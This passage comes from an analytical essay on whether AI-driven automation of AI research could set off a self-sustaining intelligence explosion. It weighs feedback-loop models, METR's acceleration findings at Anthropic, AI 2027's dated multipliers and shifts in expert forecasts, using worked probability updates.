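Tadepalli argues that a single number for software quality obscures the difference between two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work that a given number of chips delivers on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks. So returns to each kind of progress must be above 1, however high the returns to the other.

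To measure capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test set. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still had to do. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to software. He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above 1, and the returns to efficiency at only 1.07.

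He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the published ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only the capability return did, so efficiency prevented the explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect the spread of the published figures and the data are too noisy and too old for a forecast. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the 20 per cent of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest 20 per cent produced one.

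His central estimate is so close to the threshold that cutting the returns to efficiency by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion in the model. This sensitivity is the best support in the data for the chain-reaction comparison. It also means that anyone confident that an explosion will or won't happen has to be confident about a number for which estimates vary by a factor of ten.

His capability estimate is less certain than the figure of 3.45 makes it look. He treats METR's test tasks as a fair sample of AI research and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon. Agents at OpenAI still fail many research tasks far shorter than their benchmark horizons, so the share of real research that each doubling automates may be much smaller than 60 per cent.

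Forethought describes the common hypothesis that the critical threshold is reached when AI systems can do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. So the threshold need not fall at any particular degree of automation, and a company could pass it while still employing researchers.

### Whether anyone would notice

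With outside inputs held fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power (loop strength − 1). The table shows what follows at different loop strengths if algorithms start out improving threefold a year.

| Loop strength | Pace after a tenfold gain in efficiency | Time taken | Pace after a thousandfold gain | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 times the start | 28 months | 0.50 times | 9.1 years |
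| 1.0 | unchanged | 25 months | unchanged | 6.3 years |
| 1.1 | 1.26 times | 22 months | 2.0 times | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 15 months | 32 times | 1.8 years |

Feedback loops at 0.9 and 1.1 reach the tenfold gain only six months apart. By then the first is dying out and the second will run away, but neither loop's pace has changed enough from the start to stand out on a public index for a year or more. At 1.5, the change in pace is obvious within about a year.

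This is the most persuasive form of the threshold reply, but it assumes that inputs do not grow. At present, staff, chips and training runs are all growing quickly, and better AI multiplies the effect of that growth, much as a nuclear pile below the critical point multiplies stray neutrons. Suppose all three inputs triple every year, r is 1, AI help starts from zero, and the loop then stays at a constant strength L. By the equations above, the pace of algorithmic progress eventually settles at (1 + L)/(1 − L) times its pace before AI help.

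| Loop strength | Algorithmic progress after one year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 5.9 times | 19 times |

A loop close to the threshold could not have stayed hidden for a year under these conditions. Noise in public measures can hide a loop strength of 0.1 or 0.2, but a strength of 0.9 would make algorithms improve almost six times as fast. METR's higher estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic implies that algorithmic progress roughly doubled, which fits a loop strength of about 0.5. The lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, fits about 0.25. Both loop strengths should be higher if most of AI's help came in the last few months.

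The feedback can stay weak for years and then become self-sustaining, but its strength has to pass through the values in between. If inputs keep growing, that transition would look like a rapid acceleration. Someone who sees no such acceleration can reasonably conclude that the feedback is still far below the self-sustaining threshold. They can't tell how long it will stay there, because research may become much more responsive to AI capability with the next model.

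A more formal treatment of the same idea comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. For AI it is

reproduction number = (gain × share that gets through) / hardening

Gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity. Only part of that gain gets through review, testing and training to the next model. Hardening is how much more difficult the improvement makes further research. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is 20 per cent, 60 per cent of it gets through, and hardening is 15 per cent. Dividing the gain that gets through by the hardening gives 0.8, so the effects of an improvement fade from one generation to the next. If the company speeds up its reviews so that 80 per cent gets through, the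 ratio rises to 1.07 and the effects grow, although the AI is no better than before.

In this model, more chips or more staff speed up progress without changing whether the loop sustains itself. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and that one has to measure gain and hardening over several generations of models. A steep trend at one company therefore does not prove that the loop has taken off, and the lack of one does not rule it out. He also concludes that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, which holds for small disturbances around a steady path. This is compatible with the table above, where growing inputs make the approach to 1 visible but produce no distinct change there.

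The time a company needs to turn an improvement into a better model also limits how fast a loop can run away. If the reproduction number is 1.1, the extra progress takes about seven generations to double. At six months a generation, that is more than three and a half years, however many chips the company buys. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if generations never get shorter, doubling times can shrink towards zero, because each generation can bring a larger gain than the last. So shrinking doubling times alone would not show that progress is heading for a vertical asymptote.

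Burtsev also shows that measuring one company may not be enough to tell whether the feedback is self-sustaining. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through papers, departing staff or access to the same models. Together they reach 1.1, and the industry sustains an acceleration that neither company could sustain alone. Secrecy would weaken this effect, and Burtsev offers no data on how large the effect is.

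### Spurts and narrow gains

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which would cause what they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two steps that each cost 50. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to 55. Making that step a hundred times cheaper instead brings the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. The loop may sustain itself while the gains are large, but it stalls unless AI starts to improve the other step too.

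A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can be made at most twice as fast. The spurts should come first where a computer can check the result with little compute, as when an agent speeds up the software that runs a model. A better network design is harder to check, because confirming that it is better may take a large training run. The improvements that OpenAI reports its models made to its serving software, and the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, are both easy to check.

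In Burtsev's model too, research gets harder without limit as a given approach to AI nears its ceiling, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new architecture could raise the ceiling and start the loop again. A year of faster progress at one company could therefore be a spurt, the early part of an explosion, or part of the S-curve that Lambert expects.

The acceleration could also stay narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become superhuman at coding, mathematics and other easily checked work but remain mediocre at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback from the world. Progress on benchmarks made of checkable tasks would then speed up sharply, while the records of everyday work that Naam prefers barely changed.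 Someone relying on those records could miss a loop in algorithm design that was already close to sustaining itself.

Whether a narrow loop would count as a takeoff depends on how far its gains spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while optimising for benchmarks, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning after release. Such a discovery would carry over to almost everything else. Nobody has measured how likely that is.

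### What full automation would do below the threshold

Chan and colleagues describe two steps in an intelligence explosion. AI first expands the research workforce, and that workforce then builds better AI, which expands the workforce again. The first step would have a large effect even if the second were weak. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In METR's RE-Bench tests, models used about half a million tokens on tasks of up to a working day, so OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

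Suppose that full automation makes research effort only ten times as large, because scarce chips limit how much the extra workers can add, and that r is 0.7, so the feedback loop dies out. Algorithms would at first improve ten times as fast as today, but each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. In the first year they would still advance as far as they would in 3.7 years at today's pace. After about 23 months the pace would be back to today's, and algorithms would have made almost five years of progress at that pace.

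So several years of progress could arrive in a much shorter time even if r is not above 1. Showing that the loop is too weak to sustain itself rules out a runaway, but not a large jump at the moment of full automation. The size of that jump depends on how much the last steps of automation add, which we cannot learn from half-automated research.

The possible size of the jump is uncertain because nobody has run research with a workforce that grew so much so quickly. Chan and colleagues, citing Trammell's work on the limits to parallel research, note that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Some problems have to be solved one after another, hardware speed is limited, and a single training run can take three months or more. If these limits let effort grow only threefold, with the same r the pace would return to today's after 17 months. Algorithms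 would have made about 2.3 years of progress in that time, so full automation would have brought the field forward by less than a year.

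## How far should the evidence move a forecast of fast takeoff?

A company can be close to full automation without a visible speed-up, and progress can speed up while full automation is still far away. So the absence of a visible speed-up can change the probability of a fast takeoff, but it can't show whether one will happen. The size of the change depends on how likely this absence would be if a fast takeoff were near, compared with if none were. If it is equally likely in both cases, the forecast should not change.

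### A worked example

This section considers three possibilities for the next two years. An explosion could come well after progress has visibly sped up. It could come with late signs, because most of the gains arrive in the last stages of automation or because measures of progress lag. Or there could be no explosion in that time. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of seeing no clear speed-up | Product | Revised probability |
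|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion with early signs | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 6% |
| Explosion with late signs | 20% | 0.7 | 0.14 | 19% |
| No explosion | 60% | 0.9 | 0.54 | 75% |

The products add up to 0.72, and dividing each by 0.72 gives the revised probabilities. The chance of an explosion within two years falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The chance of an explosion with late signs hardly changes, so almost all of the fall comes from explosions with early signs.

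In the third column, the 0.2 is above zero because noise and delay could hide even strong early signs. The 0.7 reflects how little progress may speed up before the last stages of automation. In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's forecast, Greenblatt estimates that making research engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 per cent. The 0.9 is below 1 because progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, as it did in 2024.

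The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Explosion with early signs | Explosion with late signs | Any explosion within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| Late signs stay hidden with probability 0.9 | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Late signs stay hidden with probability 0.5 | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Early signs stay hidden with probability 0.05 | 1% | 20% | 22% |
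| Start with 35% early, 5% late | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Start with 5% early, 35% late | 1% | 31% | 32% |
| Start with 10% early, 10% late | 2% | 9% | 11% |
| Start with 30% early, 30% late | 10% | 33% | 43% |

The final forecast depends most on how likely an explosion seemed beforehand. How much the missing speed-up lowers it depends mainly on what share of explosions would give early signs. An initial forecast of 40 per cent falls to 13 per cent if all of them would, but only to 34 per cent if none would. People who agree on the data can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from it if they disagree about what an explosion looks like a year before it starts.

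The Epoch index and time horizons track much the same abilities in the same models, so after updating on the straight trend in one, there is little reason to update again on the other. Counting both in full would wrongly bring the 40 per cent down to 18.

### If the speed-up at Anthropic is real

The example assumes that nobody sees a clear speed-up. That assumption fits the public record better than it fits METR's findings at Anthropic. The example's numbers also imply that the chances of seeing a clear speed-up are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If a clear speed-up has appeared, the probability of an explosion within two years rises from 40 to 79 per cent.

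Outsiders can't check which case applies, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Someone who thinks a clear speed-up is as likely as not should average the two results, which gives a 52 per cent chance of an explosion. On these numbers, the break-even point is 28 per cent, so anyone who thinks METR's finding is more likely than that to be a clear speed-up should consider an explosion more likely than before.

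The weakest number here is the 0.1 chance that a clear speed-up appears when no explosion is near. Progress nearly doubled in pace in 2024 with hardly any help from AI, so 0.3 may be more realistic. With 0.3, a clear speed-up raises the forecast from 40 per cent only to 55, and its absence lowers it only to 30. Good evidence that AI caused the speed-up would lower the 0.3 again, which is why METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration matters to forecasters.

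### The dated multipliers of AI 2027

AI 2027 is easier to check than most forecasts because it gives dates for the speed-up. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assign a progress multiplier to each milestone, assuming that training compute does not grow.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
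| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

A superhuman coder does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that writing code would go about 100 times as fast. They still put the multiplier at only 5, because people would have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The dates follow from the last two columns. Four years of human work, done at 5 to 25 times the normal speed, takes about four months. A forum summary of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, 2025) gives a multiplier of 10 by mid-2027, between the first two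 milestones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year. Their 80 per cent range for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they concede that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the scenario's date.

All the dates in the table are still to come, so the lack of a visible speed-up in 2026 can't contradict them. But we can check whether events have kept pace with the scenario so far. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the measures and how they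 were combined. Kokotajlo uses 75 per cent, which would bring full automation of coding in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would come in early 2028.

Measured by how much AI speeds up research, reality lagged much further behind the AI 2027 scenario than it did on most other measures of pace, partly because the forecasters' starting estimate was too high. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that METR's trial, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down, came out only after AI 2027. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which made reality look further behind the scenario. They call the resulting grade arguably too harsh.

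On METR's November figures, the same measure is ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. If reality is behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead of it on acceleration, anyone grading the scenario should say which matters more for the next year. The five-month lead depends on METR's central estimate, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, AI alone would have raised the pace only about 1.2 times, and the lead would shrink or disappear.

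### Why forecasts shortened before anyone saw an explosion

The AI Futures Project has already revised its forecast in response to weak early speed-ups. At the end of 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. A significant part of the delay came from expecting AI to help less before full automation. So people who believe in a fast takeoff accepted a version of the sceptics' argument, but concluded only that the explosion would come later.

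Their dates then moved earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

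The milestone in the last row is harder to reach than an Automated Coder, so the dates alone understate the November change. The definition has also changed since AI 2027. In November it was roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the change in April, none of which was an acceleration during 2026. The forecasters switched to METR's new time-horizon data and added newer models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A forecaster who learns that the trend is steeper or the goal closer than they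 thought should expect the goal to be reached sooner, even if the trend stays straight.

The August update added a method that shows this more directly. It looks at uplift minus 1, which is the extra coding work that AI contributes for each unit of human work, and assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a coding uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the extra part, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

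log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

and gives May 2028. The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra part | Uplift of 20 reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as a rough lower bound from METR's second experiment with developers. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, but Lifland and colleagues lengthen it because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If staff overstate their uplift by a constant factor, the starting point is wrong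 but the growth rate may still be roughly right. Kokotajlo uses five months partly because researchers he respects think the growth is slower.

In this model, a smooth curve leads from a small speed-up in 2026 to full automation of coding less than two years later, so someone who trusts the model would not be surprised to see no acceleration yet. The model could still fail in a way that sceptics would predict, because the uplift could stop growing well before 20 if the remaining work is of a kind that AI learns slowly, such as judging which results to believe.

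The same update made a very fast takeoff less likely. The forecasters had left out the time that companies need to retrain models before they can use new algorithms, and adding it slowed the takeoff in their forecasting model. Brendan Halstead also gave a one-in-four chance that unknown obstacles would make the step from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task take at least six months.

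In November, an apparent acceleration did move the forecasts. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters expected one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress, and they described the finding as very unexpected. Suppose, as a guess, that one of them raised the chance for 2027 from 30 to 55 per cent. That would require evidence about 2.9 times as likely if such a researcher is near as if it is not. In the worked example, a clear speed-up favours a near explosion by a factor of 5.5, or 1.8 if speed-ups from other causes are common. A jump of this size is therefore defensible only for someone fairly confident that AI caused the speed-up.

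Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz also shortened his timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of the November revisions merely corrected a failure to update earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster pace for months. If so, the size of the revisions reflects how little weight people had given the companies' statements more than it reflects how much METR discovered.

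### Forecasters who start from different odds

In a pilot study that METR ran in 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record at predicting world events, gave 8 per cent. Using the factors from the worked example, the absence of a clear speed-up would lower these forecasts to about 11 and 4 per cent, and a clear speed-up would raise them to about 58 and 32 per cent. The two groups would still be well apart in either case because their initial forecasts differed.

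A threefold rise in the overall pace is a demanding threshold, because it requires a labour uplift of about 12 by Greenblatt's formula and his split between algorithms and training compute. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported that same uplift to METR, but METR still estimates that the overall pace has less than doubled. Either the staff overstate their uplift or most of its effect has yet to reach the models that METR scored.

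Superforecasters may be a poor guide here. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to raise the 8 per cent, but only slightly, because capabilities could have outpaced most forecasts on a steady trend, without the acceleration that the pilot asked about.

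The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, looks far more sceptical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An explosion confined to AI research could begin long before that, so these dates don't directly conflict with a fast takeoff in software. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

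Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast something closer to the event in dispute: an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. In May 2026 he put the chance of this at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. His forecast predates METR's report, so it doesn't depend on the disputed acceleration. It covers full automation but not what follows, so someone could accept Clark's 60 per cent and still think that scarce chips would keep the speed-up modest.

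In his July review of the year's evidence, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) shortened his own forecast by about a year, mostly because of useful coding agents, soaring revenue and Anthropic's reports of faster research. He considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. But he counted the charts as evidence against a new, faster pace. Claude Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, but progress seemed to return to the old rate with its successor two months later, even though staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research.

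Wiblin stressed that two models released two months apart couldn't settle the matter, and METR's later data show why. Once METR's staff could include Anthropic's unreleased models, they found that the acceleration on the index had continued. Forecasters should treat an apparent lack of speed-up across one or two releases as about equally likely under every hypothesis.

He also quotes Paul Christiano, who said in March 2026, "We no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Christiano's point was that evidence against a near takeoff had disappeared, which alone can raise a forecast. When models failed tasks that take people an hour, those failures were a good reason to expect full automation to be many years away. Once models pass nearly all the available tests, that reason is gone, whatever the shape of the trend.

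### What AI researchers said would change their minds

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before coding agents became widely useful. Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome, and they were more sceptical about explosive growth.

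This disagreement may partly reflect what each group could see. People at the companies described watching earlier objections fail one after another. But believers also tend to leave universities for these companies, which depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. The sample is also a problem because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations.

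The interviewers often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind. Eight participants pointed to coding ability, and several of them mentioned METR's time horizons. One researcher at a leading company said that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away and that you could predict when it would arrive. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week roughly a year later. Another suggestion was a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, but only estimates by Anthropic staff have put the uplift that high.

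Participants mostly named levels of ability as the signs to watch, and few proposed a rise in the rate of progress. The 2026 evidence on ability has shifted in favour of the believers. But the obstacle that both sceptics and optimists most often expected was choosing good ideas, which fifteen participants distinguished from carrying them out. The 2026 measurements show the least progress in choosing ideas, so a sceptic from 2025 need not have changed their mind.

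Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on release expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. If companies do this, the public trend would become much weaker evidence just as a takeoff was beginning, and we should raise the probability that an approaching explosion would stay hidden.

### Which forecasts the record contradicts

The record of 2026 counts most against Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI by early 2027, at least on the smooth path Greenblatt worked out for it.

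In late 2025, Greenblatt also committed to how he would update his forecast. If AI made engineers about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026 and agents usually managed tasks of nearly a day, he would move to slightly later dates and lower the odds of faster-than-trend progress. He estimates that engineers reached 1.75 in the spring, about eight months early, but agents are a little behind his forecast, judging by OpenAI's October records. So his rules support updates in both directions. If engineers had been 3 times as fast by June and agents were usually completing multi-week tasks, he would have moved his forecast much further, to about a 20 per cent chance of full automation of AI research by early 2027.

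The absence of a public speed-up does not count against most other forecasts. AI 2027 does not predict large multipliers until March 2027. Clark's forecast, the AI Futures Project's November forecasts and the Automated Coder dates all allow for little visible acceleration in 2026. The doubters predicted a steady trend, so it does not count against their forecasts either. Only METR's finding at Anthropic counts against the doubters' forecasts, and they can still attribute part of it to catching up and to faster growth in other inputs.

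### Where the data should diverge in 2027

If AI companies built a superhuman coder by March 2027 and it had the effect that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, algorithmic progress would be five times as fast. On the growth rates used earlier, the Epoch index would gain about 45 points a year instead of about 17. Even with a seven-month delay, the public index should be three points above trend by about November. A doubter would expect it to gain roughly 14 to 16 points over the year, as it has since 2024. But if a superhuman researcher arrived only in the last months of 2027, the index would show very little of its effect before 2028.

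Evidence from inside the companies should separate the two sides sooner. According to Mother Jones, six people from METR are to get "employee-like" access at Anthropic, which covers both its offices and its research staff. Believers should expect the acceleration that METR measures there to rise well above 2 during the first half of 2027. If the recent gains came mostly from catching up and from one-off increases in inputs, as doubters suspect, the ratio should stall or fall back. *2027*, by the anonymous blogger behind The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October to expect AI to speed up training and releases further over the next twelve months. Pichai has an interest in that prediction, but investors can compare it with the actual pace of releases.

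OpenAI's records of its own research offer a test that benchmarks can't. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the share would reach 80 per cent around September 2027 and 99 per cent in early 2029. This extrapolates from only two points, and OpenAI's staff may change which tasks they hand over. Naam, who finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success has grown slowly, should expect a lower share in September 2027. For all research to be automated in 2027, agents would need to complete almost all four-to-eight-hour tasks before the end of that year, along with projects that take people months.

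Pretraining may provide another data series. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, its measure of pretraining, to help pace AI development. Sustained, accelerating improvement in perplexity would be evidence for a fast takeoff, provided the companies also disclosed how much compute went into each model. Steady improvement would be only weak evidence against one, because perplexity leaves out post-training.

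The November forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, and the heads of both companies have called for a slower pace. If they pause again and no superhuman researcher arrives on time, believers can blame the pause, and doubters can say that one was never close. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know which training runs the companies stopped and how fast their research was going at the time.
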